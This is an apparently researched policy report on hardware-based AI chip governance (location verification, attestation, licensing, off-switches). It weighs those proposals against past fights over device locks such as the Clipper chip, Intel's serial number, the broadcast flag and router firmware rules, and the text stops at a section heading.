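# User-control movements as a political constraint on hardware-based AI safety measures

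## What the AI proposals and the user-control movements are

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would build rules into AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models and are sold mostly to data centres. A chip might report which country it is in, prove what software it is running, or slow down drastically when a regulator's permit expires. Policy writers call this approach on-chip governance, or hardware-enabled mechanisms.

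Some tractors already reject a replacement part that fits and works until the manufacturer approves it through software. A chip that will not run without a licence would use the same method. Low-level code in the device checks for a digital signature that only the holder of a particular cryptographic key can produce. The farmer owns the tractor and the cloud company owns the chip, but neither holds the key, so someone else controls what the device does.

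For about thirty years people have organised against such locks in phones, cars, televisions, routers, PCs and farm machinery. These campaigns are user-control movements, which seek to let the owner of a device decide what it runs and who may repair it. They matter to AI policy because the opponent in engineering papers on AI chips is usually a smuggler or a rival state, while the history of consumer devices shows that lawful owners can also oppose such locks and win support from legislators.

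### Signed firmware, roots of trust and remote attestation

Firmware is software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware. It is stored in memory that survives a loss of power. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that almost all electronic devices contain firmware and that many never receive an update.

To sign firmware, the manufacturer first runs it through a hash function, which reduces any file to a short number that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. The manufacturer then uses a secret private key to turn that number into a signature, which it ships with the firmware. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. When the chip powers on, a small piece of unalterable code recomputes the hash, checks it against the signature, and starts the firmware only if the two match. The firmware can then check the next layer of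 software in the same way, and each layer can check the one above it. Engineers call this sequence secure boot.

This is valuable to owners because an intruder who breaks into a server cannot plant doctored firmware on it. But the check also rejects the owner's own firmware, since that lacks the right signature too. A firmware lock is any such check that rejects parts, programs or settings that the maker or a regulator has not approved. Parts pairing, the practice behind the tractor example, is a firmware lock that ties a replacement part to one device.

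The chain of checks starts with a component that cannot itself be checked, which engineers call the root of trust. NIST's glossary entry *Hardware root of trust* describes a combination of hardware and firmware that is "inherently trusted", and NIST's *roots of trust* describes "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the root on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator rests on keys that the company fuses into the silicon at manufacture. A buyer cannot replace those keys.

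Secure boot acts inside the device. Remote attestation carries the result outside, to somebody who cannot see the machine. The usual vocabulary comes from IETF's *RFC 9334*, a document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards. An "attester" (the device) produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises that evidence, and a "relying party" uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the device. NVIDIA runs the procedure on its newer data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work:

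1. A program on the server asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements with a credential that traces back to NVIDIA's root of trust.
3. The program sends the signed measurements over a secure channel to NVIDIA's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

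The GPU's owner can watch all of this, because NVIDIA publishes the program's source code, but cannot change the outcome. NVIDIA wrote the list of acceptable values, and the signing key stays in the chip. In this service the owner is also the person reading the dashboard, so there is little to quarrel about. The trouble starts when the relying party is somebody else. The IETF document gives the example of a bank whose systems might turn away any machine that is not in a known good state. Such a machine still runs whatever its owner likes. It just can't bank. (One answer, owner override, would let owners alter what their own devices report, and would leave the bank with no reason to believe the report.)

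### The on-chip proposals and their readiness

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, consolidated the proposals published between 2022 and 2026 into 20 mechanisms and rated each on a four-step scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a production system or functional prototype exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no new research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is an idea without a clear route to a product. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

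Eight of the 20 proposals count as deployable now in at least one form. They include cloud companies' billing records, power metering, analysis of customs data, physical inspections and export controls. None of the eight puts a lock inside a device the customer owns. The proposals that do are further from deployment, and the closest are software-based location checks and attestation built on existing commercial hardware.

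Location verification is meant to catch chips smuggled past export controls. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its own unique key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has made a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres, and the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location. Real internet traffic is slower and takes detours, so practical systems use looser rules to convert delay into distance, which leaves some room for cheating. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that slowing the reply gains a smuggler little, because a regulator can assume the worst about any chip whose location is uncertain. Speeding it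 up over a rented private fibre line is the greater worry, since the chip then appears closer to the server than it is.

According to the same report, the scheme works only if chips hold private keys that their owners cannot read. An owner who could read a chip's key could copy it to another chip in a permitted country and let that chip answer the challenges. A location check that respected the wishes of the free-software campaigners described below therefore could not verify where a chip is.

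The scheme is cheap by the industry's standards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report a rudimentary prototype on the H100. They also note that the method cannot check chips in crates or warehouses, because a chip can't respond to challenges until someone installs and connects it. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that cleared a House committee in March 2026, would require some form of location verification on exported AI chips.

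Workload attestation would have the chip count the computation it performs and sign the count. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but regulators rely on developers to report the figure. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three increasingly ambitious goals: measuring how much computation took place, telling AI training apart from other work, and verifying details such as whether a developer ran a particular safety test. The last would rely on a trusted execution environment, a region of the chip that even the machine's operator cannot inspect. NVIDIA built such a region into its chips so that cloud customers could keep secrets from their cloud provider. Using it to check developers would reverse that arrangement, because the person with physical access to the chip would be the one under suspicion. In 2024 it also covered only one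 GPU at a time, while large training runs use thousands. A developer could evade the count more simply by splitting a run among several data centres.

*5G CATS*, a November 2026 paper, is useful on the line between these reporting schemes and the rest. As *5G CATS* (2026) has it, NVIDIA's attestation covers the state of a chip's firmware and says nothing about where the chip is. Its fleet-monitoring software and the timing schemes produce a report and leave enforcement to the exporter, the regulator or an inspector. (The paper's own design uses the 5G phone network and a special chip to add the enforcement step.)

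Offline licensing would enforce without any inspector. A chip would work fully only while it held a signed permit good for a set amount of computation, which an operator could load without a network connection. O’Gara and colleagues break the mechanism into three parts:

- The licence carries a signature from the licensing authority, the identity number of one chip, and a serial number that only counts upwards, so that an operator can neither copy a licence to a second chip nor use it twice.
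- The meter tracks how much work the chip has done, for instance by counting clock cycles.
- The throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. A version from the research organisation RAND would drop an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its performance.

Intel On Demand, a similar scheme already in commercial use, makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of processors they have already bought. Secure boot is also similar but stricter in one respect, since a device with unapproved firmware does not start at all.

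An attacker with a good laboratory might defeat a single licence check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) therefore proposes spreading the check across the chip, in thousands of tiny circuits that each control a small but necessary operation. Each circuit keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls by one with each operation. At zero the circuit stops and the chip's output becomes useless. Petrie chose this "deadman's switch" because nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and offline. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of an H100. Ansari doubts that estimate, because protection against power analysis and glitching would add to it.

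Petrie also lists what could go wrong for an honest owner. If somebody destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, the chips would stop permanently. If the network failed, they would stop when the current licences ran out, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days and, in the worst case, delivering new ones by hand. The paper does not cover who the authoriser should be or on what grounds it should grant licences. That is a reasonable limit for a circuit design, but owners and their legislators would argue about those questions first.

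The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, from Petrie and other researchers in 2024. It would put a second processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys its own secrets if somebody opens it. This "guarantee processor" would monitor every instruction and data transfer, so it could count computation, record which data went into training, or require a licence approved by a majority of a group of governments. Its designers recommend open-source components so that anyone could audit the checking logic. They also say early versions "may need to compromise on security".

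| Proposal | Aim | What the owner cannot control | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Expose smuggled chips | The chip's private key | Near-term as software, according to Ansari; in limited use since |
| Attestation of workloads | Check claims about AI training | The chip's private key and the approved list | Requires R&D, though attestation of firmware is on sale |
| Offline licensing | Make diverted chips useless | The licensing authority's key | Requires R&D; Intel sells something similar for ordinary processors |
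| Embedded off-switches | The same, against well-equipped attackers | The authoriser's key | Requires R&D; a design on paper |
| FlexHEG | Enforce rules that several states agree on | Everything inside the sealed enclosure | Requires R&D; a design on paper |

Several of these designs need on-chip metering. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Ansari rates remote disablement as technically in need of R&D and politically speculative, because few states would let a foreign government hold an off-switch for their data centres.

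The software measures in the table are developing faster than the April 2026 ratings reflect. In 2025 NVIDIA introduced its fleet-monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional, read-only service that customers install themselves, and said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The trade publication Converge Digest (2026) reported the tool's general release in May. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, so that they could prove the identity and location of their hardware to US export officials. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It still cannot switch anything off, but in about a year it went from being optional to being a requirement for one group of owners.

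### The movements

The right-to-repair movement is the largest and the most practical. It brings together independent repair shops, farmers, consumer groups and sellers of spare parts, who want manufacturers to give owners and independent mechanics the same parts, tools and manuals that authorised dealers get. The main US coalition names Apple and John Deere as its opponents and works mostly in state capitals. The Repair Association's *Learn About the Right to Repair* lists 10 states that have passed laws, 80 bills introduced in the current session, and active bills in 29 states. The laws it counts vary widely in breadth.

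Campaigners against digital rights management (DRM), the technical limits on how a buyer may copy or use digital works, started with music, films and e-books. The best known are the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, and the campaign Defective by Design. They object to the lock itself, so they oppose restricting a film to approved players even if those players can be repaired.

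Of the user-control movements, the free-software movement demands the most. The Free Software Foundation, which the programmer Richard Stallman founded in 1985, holds that users should be free to run, study, change and share the programs they use. It does not consider publishing the source code enough. TiVo, a maker of television recorders, used software under the foundation's licence and released the code as required, but its recorders would not run versions that owners had changed, because those versions lacked TiVo's signature. The foundation responded in 2007 with version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which requires sellers of consumer products containing software under the licence to provide any information, including keys, that owners need to install modified versions. The rule does not cover products sold only for business use, such as data-centre equipment.

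These aims overlap in most disputes, and the same people are often involved, but the movements would accept different outcomes. A repair campaigner can accept signed firmware if independent shops get the tool that pairs new parts. An anti-DRM campaigner wants the lock removed, or at least wants breaking it to be legal. A free-software campaigner wants owners to be able to replace the software, which requires control of the key. By that last standard, FlexHEG's open-source checking logic would have the same problem as TiVo, because owners could read the code but couldn't change what runs on their devices.

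### Section 1201

All three movements repeatedly conflict with the same American statute, Section 1201 of the copyright code, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It forbids breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it forbids making, selling or otherwise supplying tools designed mainly for breaking such measures. Congress had pirated films and music in mind, but copyright also covers computer programs, including firmware, so a lock on a tractor's firmware can count as a lock on a copyrighted work. Somebody who breaks the lock to fix the tractor may violate federal law without copying anything.

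In 2004 two federal appeals courts ruled against a maker of garage-door openers and a maker of printers that had invoked the section against rivals selling compatible remote controls and toner-cartridge chips. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a free-speech challenge to the section that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had brought for a security researcher and an inventor.

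Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, grants exemptions from the statute's ban for classes of works where it hinders lawful uses. Anyone may petition for an exemption. Each one expires after three years unless the Librarian renews it, though renewal has become fairly routine when nobody objects. The ninth round ended in October 2024, and the next is due in 2027.

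The Librarian of Congress can exempt the act of breaking a lock but not the sale of tools for breaking it. An owner with an exemption may therefore bypass the lock on a machine, but a company that sold software for the purpose would still face a lawsuit. Few owners can write that software themselves, so most have no means of using an exemption. This explains much of the movements' later strategy. State repair laws that require manufacturers to hand over their own tools avoid the problem, because an owner who uses the official tool has not broken any lock.

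### Six questions

Six questions make it possible to compare disputes as different as those over tractors and televisions with each other and with the AI proposals.

- Whom does the lock protect? Secure boot protects the owner from intruders, parts pairing protects the maker's sales (makers usually add safety), and other locks protect neighbours or the public. An off-switch in an AI chip would belong with these last.
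- Who owns the device? A household with a broken phone makes a different witness at a hearing from a company with 10,000 GPUs.
- Who holds the key? It may be the manufacturer, a government, an outside body, or in a few designs the owner.
- Who opposed the lock, and did the opponents include anyone with money or votes?
- What did the law decide? Some of these fights ended in a court or an agency and others in a legislature, and a few never reached any of them because the maker gave up first.
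- What design survived? Where the final lock differs from the one its backers first proposed, the difference is a rough measure of what the opposition was able to win.

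## The Clipper chip and Intel's processor serial number

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls, and a plan for government agencies to keep a copy of every chip's key. The chip would have protected calls from eavesdroppers but let any police force with a wiretap order listen in. It resembles the AI proposals more closely than most locks on consumer devices do, because a government would have held the key instead of a manufacturer.

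The plan was urgent because AT&T was about to sell a desktop unit that encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the usual commercial cipher of the time. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, officials feared that criminals would use the unit to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a National Security Agency (NSA) design and promised to buy the modified units in bulk. The Justice Department planned a first order of about 9,000 units at roughly $1,000 each, and a White House (1993) directive required the Attorney General to pay for the devices with forfeited assets.

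### The split key and the access field

Inside a secure vault, the manufacturer wrote a permanent secret number, the unit key, into each chip. It formed this key, U, from two random 80-bit numbers as U = U1 ⊕ U2, where ⊕ compares the numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. NIST would store one number and the Treasury Department the other. Neither could learn anything about U from its own number, because every possible value of U was equally likely without the other.

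A tapped call would have gone like this:

1. The two phones agree on a fresh session key, K, and their chips scramble the conversation with it, using a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack.
2. Each chip also sends a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contains K encrypted under U, and the chip's serial number, N. A "family key" F, common to all the chips, encrypts the whole field.
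3. Police with a wiretap order open the field with F and read N.
4. They show their authorisation to both agencies, which release U1 and U2 for that one chip.
5. They combine the halves into U, use U to recover K, and use K to decrypt the call.

In July 1993 the White House aide John Podesta answered 114 questions from a working group of companies and privacy advocates. Podesta wrote that the scheme could not force owners to incriminate themselves, because they would not know their own keys. The cipher, Skipjack, had to stay secret, because anyone who knew it could have built a phone that used it without the access field. That confined Clipper to tamper-resistant hardware, because software is easy to change and engineers had struggled to devise a secure software version. Designers of sealed enclosures for AI chips face the same problem, since they too must protect a device from its owner.

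Because the cipher, Skipjack, was secret, buyers had to trust that it was strong. The government let a small panel of outside experts study it, and they saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Skipjack's 80-bit keys gave it 2^24, or about 16 million, times as many possible keys as DES. But few opponents based their case on the cipher's strength, since the government's access worked equally well with a strong cipher.

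### Who opposed it

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the Clipper initiative as a "voluntary program", and NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185* (1994), which adopted the design as a federal standard, did not require even federal agencies to use it. The administration instead hoped that large government orders would make Clipper the default for everybody else.

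Many people suspected that the voluntary scheme would later become compulsory. When asked in 1993 whether the administration would restrict stronger encryption if the voluntary approach failed, the White House called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. NIST said the next year that the administration would not propose such a law. But the suspicion had some basis. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI argued for prohibiting any cryptography the police could not decrypt in real time.

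The coalition against the Clipper chip was unusually broad. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes young digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) working alongside the Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who organised by mailing list and planned boycotts of AT&T. More than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates signed a protest letter in January 1994, including Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had published the idea of public-key cryptography. Twenty-six computer companies, including Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and even AT&T, had already criticised the plan through their trade association. In Congress the early critics were mostly Democrats, such as Patrick Leahy, John Kerry and Ed Markey. The Republicans Conrad Burns, John Ashcroft and Bob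 Goodlatte became prominent later, when the administration revived the idea in other forms.

The opponents' numbers should be read with caution. An internet petition organised by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility received more than 10,000 responses in two weeks, according to the group's own bulletin, CPSR (1994). The campaigners' press release, *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*, reports more than 47,000 signatures by the time they delivered the petition to the White House. Kehl and colleagues report that two of the 320 comments NIST received on the standard were favourable. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of the 320, so the comments are better evidence of how well the opponents could organise than of general opinion.

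A Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans is better evidence. Stanton McCandlish (1994) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation emailed the results under the heading *80% of even the NONnet public oppose Clipper*. Two-thirds of respondents put the privacy of phone calls above preserving the police's ability to tap them, and 80 per cent opposed Clipper after interviewers described it. The 80 per cent figure depends on that description, so the two-thirds figure is probably more reliable.

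Customers were as unenthusiastic as poll respondents. CPSR's bulletin had put expected purchases at 70,000. But according to the Crypto Museum, the US government was the only major customer for AT&T's unit, and many units sat in unopened boxes for more than ten years.

### Why the government gave it up

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published details of a flaw that undermined the Clipper chip's guarantee of police access. By January 1995 a market analyst was calling Clipper dead, and officials conceded this within three years of its launch, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). The administration still wanted police access and proposed that private companies hold the keys and that software replace the chip, but it dropped this plan too in late 1997.

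Kehl and colleagues treat Blaze's discovery as decisive. Jarvis and Martin disagree, and they have the better evidence. They interviewed 11 people from the dispute, including the NSA's former general counsel Stewart Baker and Bruce McConnell, former co-chair of the administration's committee on encryption. None of them named the flaw as decisive. Most gave the greatest weight to the technology industry's warning that it would lose foreign customers. The sample was small (the researchers had approached 55 people), the memories were more than 20 years old, and lobbyists tend to claim credit. But Dorothy Denning, the computer scientist who was Clipper's best-known academic defender, also thought that industry had perhaps mattered most. The one clear dissenter, an NSA technical director, credited court rulings and public anger over privacy.

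The industry's warning was credible because of how the scheme worked. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals could avoid it, and Podesta conceded that people intent on thwarting wiretaps would buy something else. Honest customers gained little from choosing the one product with a government key, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose keys the U.S. government held. The law professor Michael Froomkin pointed out in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) that wiretap-ready American products would lose sales wherever buyers could get comparable ones without the wiretap feature. Such alternatives were already available. In June 1993, a trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. Blaze adds that encryption software on ordinary computers had by then become about as fast as expensive special-purpose chips.

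Nobody tested the prediction of lost sales, but it was an effective argument because officials could not refute it. Baker thought that a different arrangement might have sold, such as one in which Turkey held the keys to phones sold in Turkey, but he said that no one looked closely at the industry's claim and that no one would have believed an NSA market study. When the administration instead sought the industry's cooperation by letting companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build in key recovery, 11 firms formed an alliance to work on it in October 1996, and more than 50 eventually joined. Jarvis and Martin could not establish whether these firms ever intended to build it. The governments of other rich countries then declined to back the scheme, and in October 1997 the European Commission rejected it outright, which left American firms with no foreign market for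 escrowed products.

Baker's explanation of the politics is useful for understanding later disputes. In Baker's view, privacy groups alone would probably have lost, but "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins".

### The wiretap law that passed

Congress did pass a surveillance mandate in 1994, the year NIST adopted the Clipper standard. The FBI feared that digital telephone exchanges would make wiretaps impossible, and the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) required phone companies to keep their networks open to lawful interception. Privacy advocates fought the bill and won a concession that a phone company need not decrypt a customer's call unless the company supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt the call. The law does not stop customers from encrypting their own calls.

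These two outcomes only partly support the view that a government can impose duties on a few regulated firms but not on devices that millions of people buy. Clipper never imposed a duty on anyone, so its failure is weak evidence about mandates. CALEA did not give police access to calls that customers encrypted themselves, which was Clipper's purpose. A customer could legally use an encrypting phone and leave police with an unintelligible recording. Having only a few firms to deal with is also not enough. Officials had won over AT&T, whose secure phone had worried them, but this helped little because customers could refuse the product.

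A more convincing difference between the cases is who had to comply and whether anyone could avoid it. CALEA applied to exchanges that the phone companies owned and operated, which households had no reason to think about. It also applied to every carrier, so a company that complied did not risk losing customers to one that didn't. If a foreign network had been able to sell wiretap-free phone lines to Americans, the carriers might have fought as hard as the software industry did.

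### Intel's serial number

In January 1999, six years after Clipper, Intel announced that each Pentium III, its new PC processor, would carry a unique serial number that software could read and send over the internet. The feature had no government behind it. Intel presented it as a security feature for online shopping, since merchants could use the number to help confirm who was buying.

Opponents of Intel's processor serial number objected that it identified people, although it did not lock anything on their computers. If every website could ask for the same number, companies could pool what they knew about the computer's owner. In *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products*, Jason Catlett, president of the privacy company Junkbusters, compared it to the Social Security number, which credit bureaus use to link their records. Users could switch the number off, but it came back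 on at every restart, according to a news report cited in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999).

On 25 January Junkbusters, EPIC and Privacy International called for a boycott, and Intel gave way the same day. CNNMoney's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that the serial number would now be off unless the user turned it on. The boycott had cost Intel nothing, since it was only a few hours old and the chip had not yet gone on sale. The company had been talking to the privacy groups for some time, and a spokesman told Computerworld New Zealand that it had made the decision that morning, after meeting them the week before. Intel more likely gave way to avoid launching its main product during a dispute about spying.

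Intel's retreat was limited. It left the chips it had already made unchanged and wrote a control program that PC makers were to install on the hard disk or supply on a CD. According to a PC manual of the period (in the section *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*), the number is on until somebody installs this program. The number was therefore turned off only by software, and other software might turn it back on. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Intel's chief executive that the default hardly mattered, because websites could come to require the number. On 26 February privacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to stop Intel from shipping PCs with the feature at all, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). A Republican state legislator in Arizona planned a bill to ban the chip's sale there. Intel left the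 number out of its next generation, the Pentium 4, in 2000.

The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper, noticed that Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its processors, but the boycott was against Intel. Sun's chips ran workstations and servers, which companies mostly bought, while the Pentium III was going into family homes. AI accelerators are much more like Sun's chips, and data-centre operators already record the serial numbers of their equipment. The AI proposals would also expose less to strangers, because a location check keeps the chip's key secret, whereas any program on a Pentium III could read its serial number and repeat it.

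### Clipper as a warning about AI chips

In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Washington think tank CSIS presents Clipper as a "historical warning" about the Chip Security Act, the location-verification bill. CSIS says that Clipper set off a global backlash, that European and Asian firms sold alternatives by promising privacy and sovereignty, and that American companies lost business. It argues that chips with built-in American controls would give foreign competitors the same opportunity.

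The evidence that Clipper cost American firms foreign sales is weak. CSIS gives no figures for the losses, and Clipper sold too little outside government to have driven many foreign customers away. The 143 foreign products existed within two months of the announcement, so most of them must have predated it. The trade association that counted them blamed export controls, which kept American firms from selling strong encryption abroad. The largest estimate of the period, a 1998 projection of $35 billion to $95 billion in losses over five years, was also for those controls. Clipper does show that the fear of losing foreign sales can defeat a policy before the losses occur.

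That fear already extends to AI chips, since China complained in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 chip might contain a backdoor. CSIS also points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they were concerned about US control through its software. The F-35 is a closer parallel than Clipper in one way, because its buyers are foreign governments rather than people making phone calls.

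Other differences weaken the warning. Clipper let the government decrypt private conversations, while a location check reveals only a chip's approximate location. Clipper was voluntary, so American companies could keep selling phones without it, but the Chip Security Act would bind every American exporter of the chips it covers. The bill also excludes consumer hardware, so it would not affect most of the people who answered the Time/CNN poll.

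The greatest difference between Clipper and AI chips is that AI chips have far fewer substitutes. One programmer, Philip Zimmermann, wrote the encryption program PGP and gave it away, and dozens of foreign firms sold rival encryption products. According to CSIS, designing a leading AI chip costs upwards of $500 million, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors in 2023. A customer who dislikes the location check on an American accelerator therefore has few alternatives. They could rent time on a cloud company's chips, though that company would face the same check, or they could buy Chinese chips. CSIS notes that Beijing has used earlier American export controls to justify heavy investment in its own chip firms, and expects it to use tracking requirements in the same way. If those firms start selling comparable chips abroad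 in large numbers, the industry argument that defeated Clipper will apply to AI chips too.

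## Two US device rules: the broadcast flag and Wi-Fi router firmware

Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and radio equipment in the United States, has twice ordered every manufacturer of a product to make it resist changes by its owner. In 2003 it required digital televisions to obey a copy-control marker called the broadcast flag, and in 2014 it required makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment to stop users from reprogramming the radio. A court struck down the broadcast flag rule before it took effect. The Wi-Fi rule survived after the FCC explained that it was narrower than it had seemed.

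### How the flag worked

In the early 2000s American television was switching from analogue to digital transmission, which Congress aimed to complete by the end of 2006. Film studios and broadcasters told the FCC that viewers would share digital programmes online, and that the most valuable programmes would then move to pay television. The FCC accepted this argument in November 2003, although it conceded that the threat was "not imminent".

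The flag was a short code inside the broadcast signal. It encrypted nothing, and stations could choose whether to send it. The duties fell on the receiver. Under the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), the rule covered any product with a demodulator, the circuit that turns a broadcast signal back into data, if it was made on or after 1 July 2005. That included tuner cards for PCs as well as televisions. A flagged programme could leave the product only by certain routes, chiefly these:

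- an analogue output
- a digital output with a protection technology that the FCC had approved
- an ordinary digital connection from a computer to its monitor, at no more than 350,000 pixels a frame, which is about the sharpness of a DVD
- a recording that only the same machine could play, or one made by an approved method

If a product had not checked a programme for a flag, nearly the same limits applied, so a manufacturer gained nothing by leaving out the check.

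Owners had reasons to get around the broadcast flag, so the FCC added "robustness" requirements, under which an ordinary user with widely available tools must not be able to defeat the protection. The FCC's list of such tools included screwdrivers and soldering irons, as well as debuggers and decompilers, which programmers use to inspect and alter software. Open-source TV software could hardly meet that standard, because anyone may change it and its developer can't promise that a user with a debugger will fail to remove the check.

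### The libraries' lawsuit

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had opposed the scheme from the start. According to its *FNPRM Comments*, the EFF had attended every meeting of the group that discussed the design and had filed a minority opinion. The FCC adopted the rule even though thousands of people had written to it, many of them to object. Two commissioners dissented in part because the rule allowed stations to flag material that was already in the public domain.

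Nine organisations then sued. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge lists them as itself, five library associations, two consumer federations and the EFF. Philips, which made televisions, had told the FCC that the agency lacked the power to impose the flag, but no manufacturer joined the suit. The libraries could go to court without the computer industry's support, which Clipper's opponents had needed to change the White House's position, because a lawsuit required a good legal argument and one person whom the rule would hurt.

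The Motion Picture Association of America, which had joined the case on the FCC's side, argued that the rule injured none of the nine groups challenging it, and the judges asked for more evidence. The groups submitted 13 affidavits, and one from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University, was enough for the case to proceed. Hoon's library helped a professor put short clips from a Univision talk show on a password-protected site for a distance-learning Spanish course. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, and the flag would probably have stopped it.

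The D.C. Circuit's *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005) settled the case on the agency's authority alone. The FCC could not name a statute that let it regulate what viewers did with a programme. It relied instead on "ancillary jurisdiction", an implied power to support the duties that Congress has given it explicitly. Earlier Supreme Court decisions had set two conditions for using that power:

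1. The subject of the rule must fall within the FCC's general authority over communication by wire or radio.
2. The rule must reasonably help the FCC to carry out a duty that Congress assigned to it.

To meet the first condition, the FCC relied on the Communications Act of 1934, which defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" for receiving it. The agency argued that this let it regulate a television set at any time. The judges read the definition more narrowly, as covering apparatus only while it takes part in a transmission. The flag took effect only after the programme had arrived, and it did not change how a station broadcast or whether a set could pick up the signal. The judges therefore called the rule "ancillary to nothing" and held that it failed the first condition.

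The judges found support in the history of the Act. The FCC admitted that it had never used its implied power over equipment in this way. In 1962 Congress passed a law giving the FCC specific power to require that televisions receive every channel, and in 1982 it gave the agency specific power over household electronics that malfunctioned near radio transmitters. Neither law would have been necessary if the agency already controlled receivers. The judges also cited a case about the Sears Tower in Chicago, which could cause ghost images on nearby televisions. The FCC had said that it could not stop construction, and another appeals court had agreed that affecting a broadcast was not the same as taking part in one.

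The decision came on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline for manufacturers. The judges did not rule on the libraries' other arguments, that the flag conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC had reasoned badly. Congress could therefore have revived the rule with a short statute. The flag's supporters promised to ask for one, according to the Cato Institute's *Broadcast Flag Burning*, a commentary that welcomed the ruling. In 2006 a Senate committee added the necessary authority to a large telecommunications bill, but the full Senate never voted on the bill. The FCC deleted the unused rules in 2011.

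Congress set a firm date for ending analogue broadcasts, and stations finished the change in June 2009 without the flag. The main networks kept broadcasting drama and major sports for free. This is only weak evidence against the FCC's prediction that studios would hold back their best programmes, because streaming has changed the business in ways unforeseen in 2003.

### Weather radar and the router rule

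Early in 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration reported interference with the weather radars that detect dangerous winds around airports. The radars use frequencies between 5.6 and 5.65 GHz, close to those of 5 GHz Wi-Fi. Any Wi-Fi device that shares radar frequencies must check for radar pulses and switch channels when it detects them.

The FCC's *Revision of Part 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2014) reports that most of the offending devices were approved only for other frequencies. Their software settings had been changed to move them into the radar band, and they were running at high power from elevated sites. Investigators traced no case to approved equipment that was working properly. The operators that the FCC pursued were companies, including AT&T and several small internet providers, so there was little sign that households were causing the interference.

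Software could do this because manufacturers build one radio for the whole world. The hardware can typically tune from the 4 GHz range to almost 6 GHz, and a software setting keeps it within the limits of the country where it is sold. In March 2014 the FCC therefore required manufacturers to prevent unauthorised software changes in unlicensed 5 GHz devices. Manufacturers could choose the method but had to describe it when they applied for approval to sell a product.

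During the same proceeding the FCC rejected several stronger measures that resemble the current proposals for AI chips. The broadcasters' trade association wanted a device to stop working if its owner altered the software, and Cisco wanted an altered device to lose the use of the radar frequencies. The FCC thought that either measure would add cost and complexity for doubtful benefit once manufacturers had secured the software. It declined to make each device transmit an identity that would help inspectors find it. It also declined to make devices check their location against a database of radar sites, because the expense would be out of proportion to the extra protection. The FCC rejected these measures even though it was dealing with an aviation hazard, and it did so before router owners had taken much notice of the proceeding.

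### The guidance that named DD-WRT

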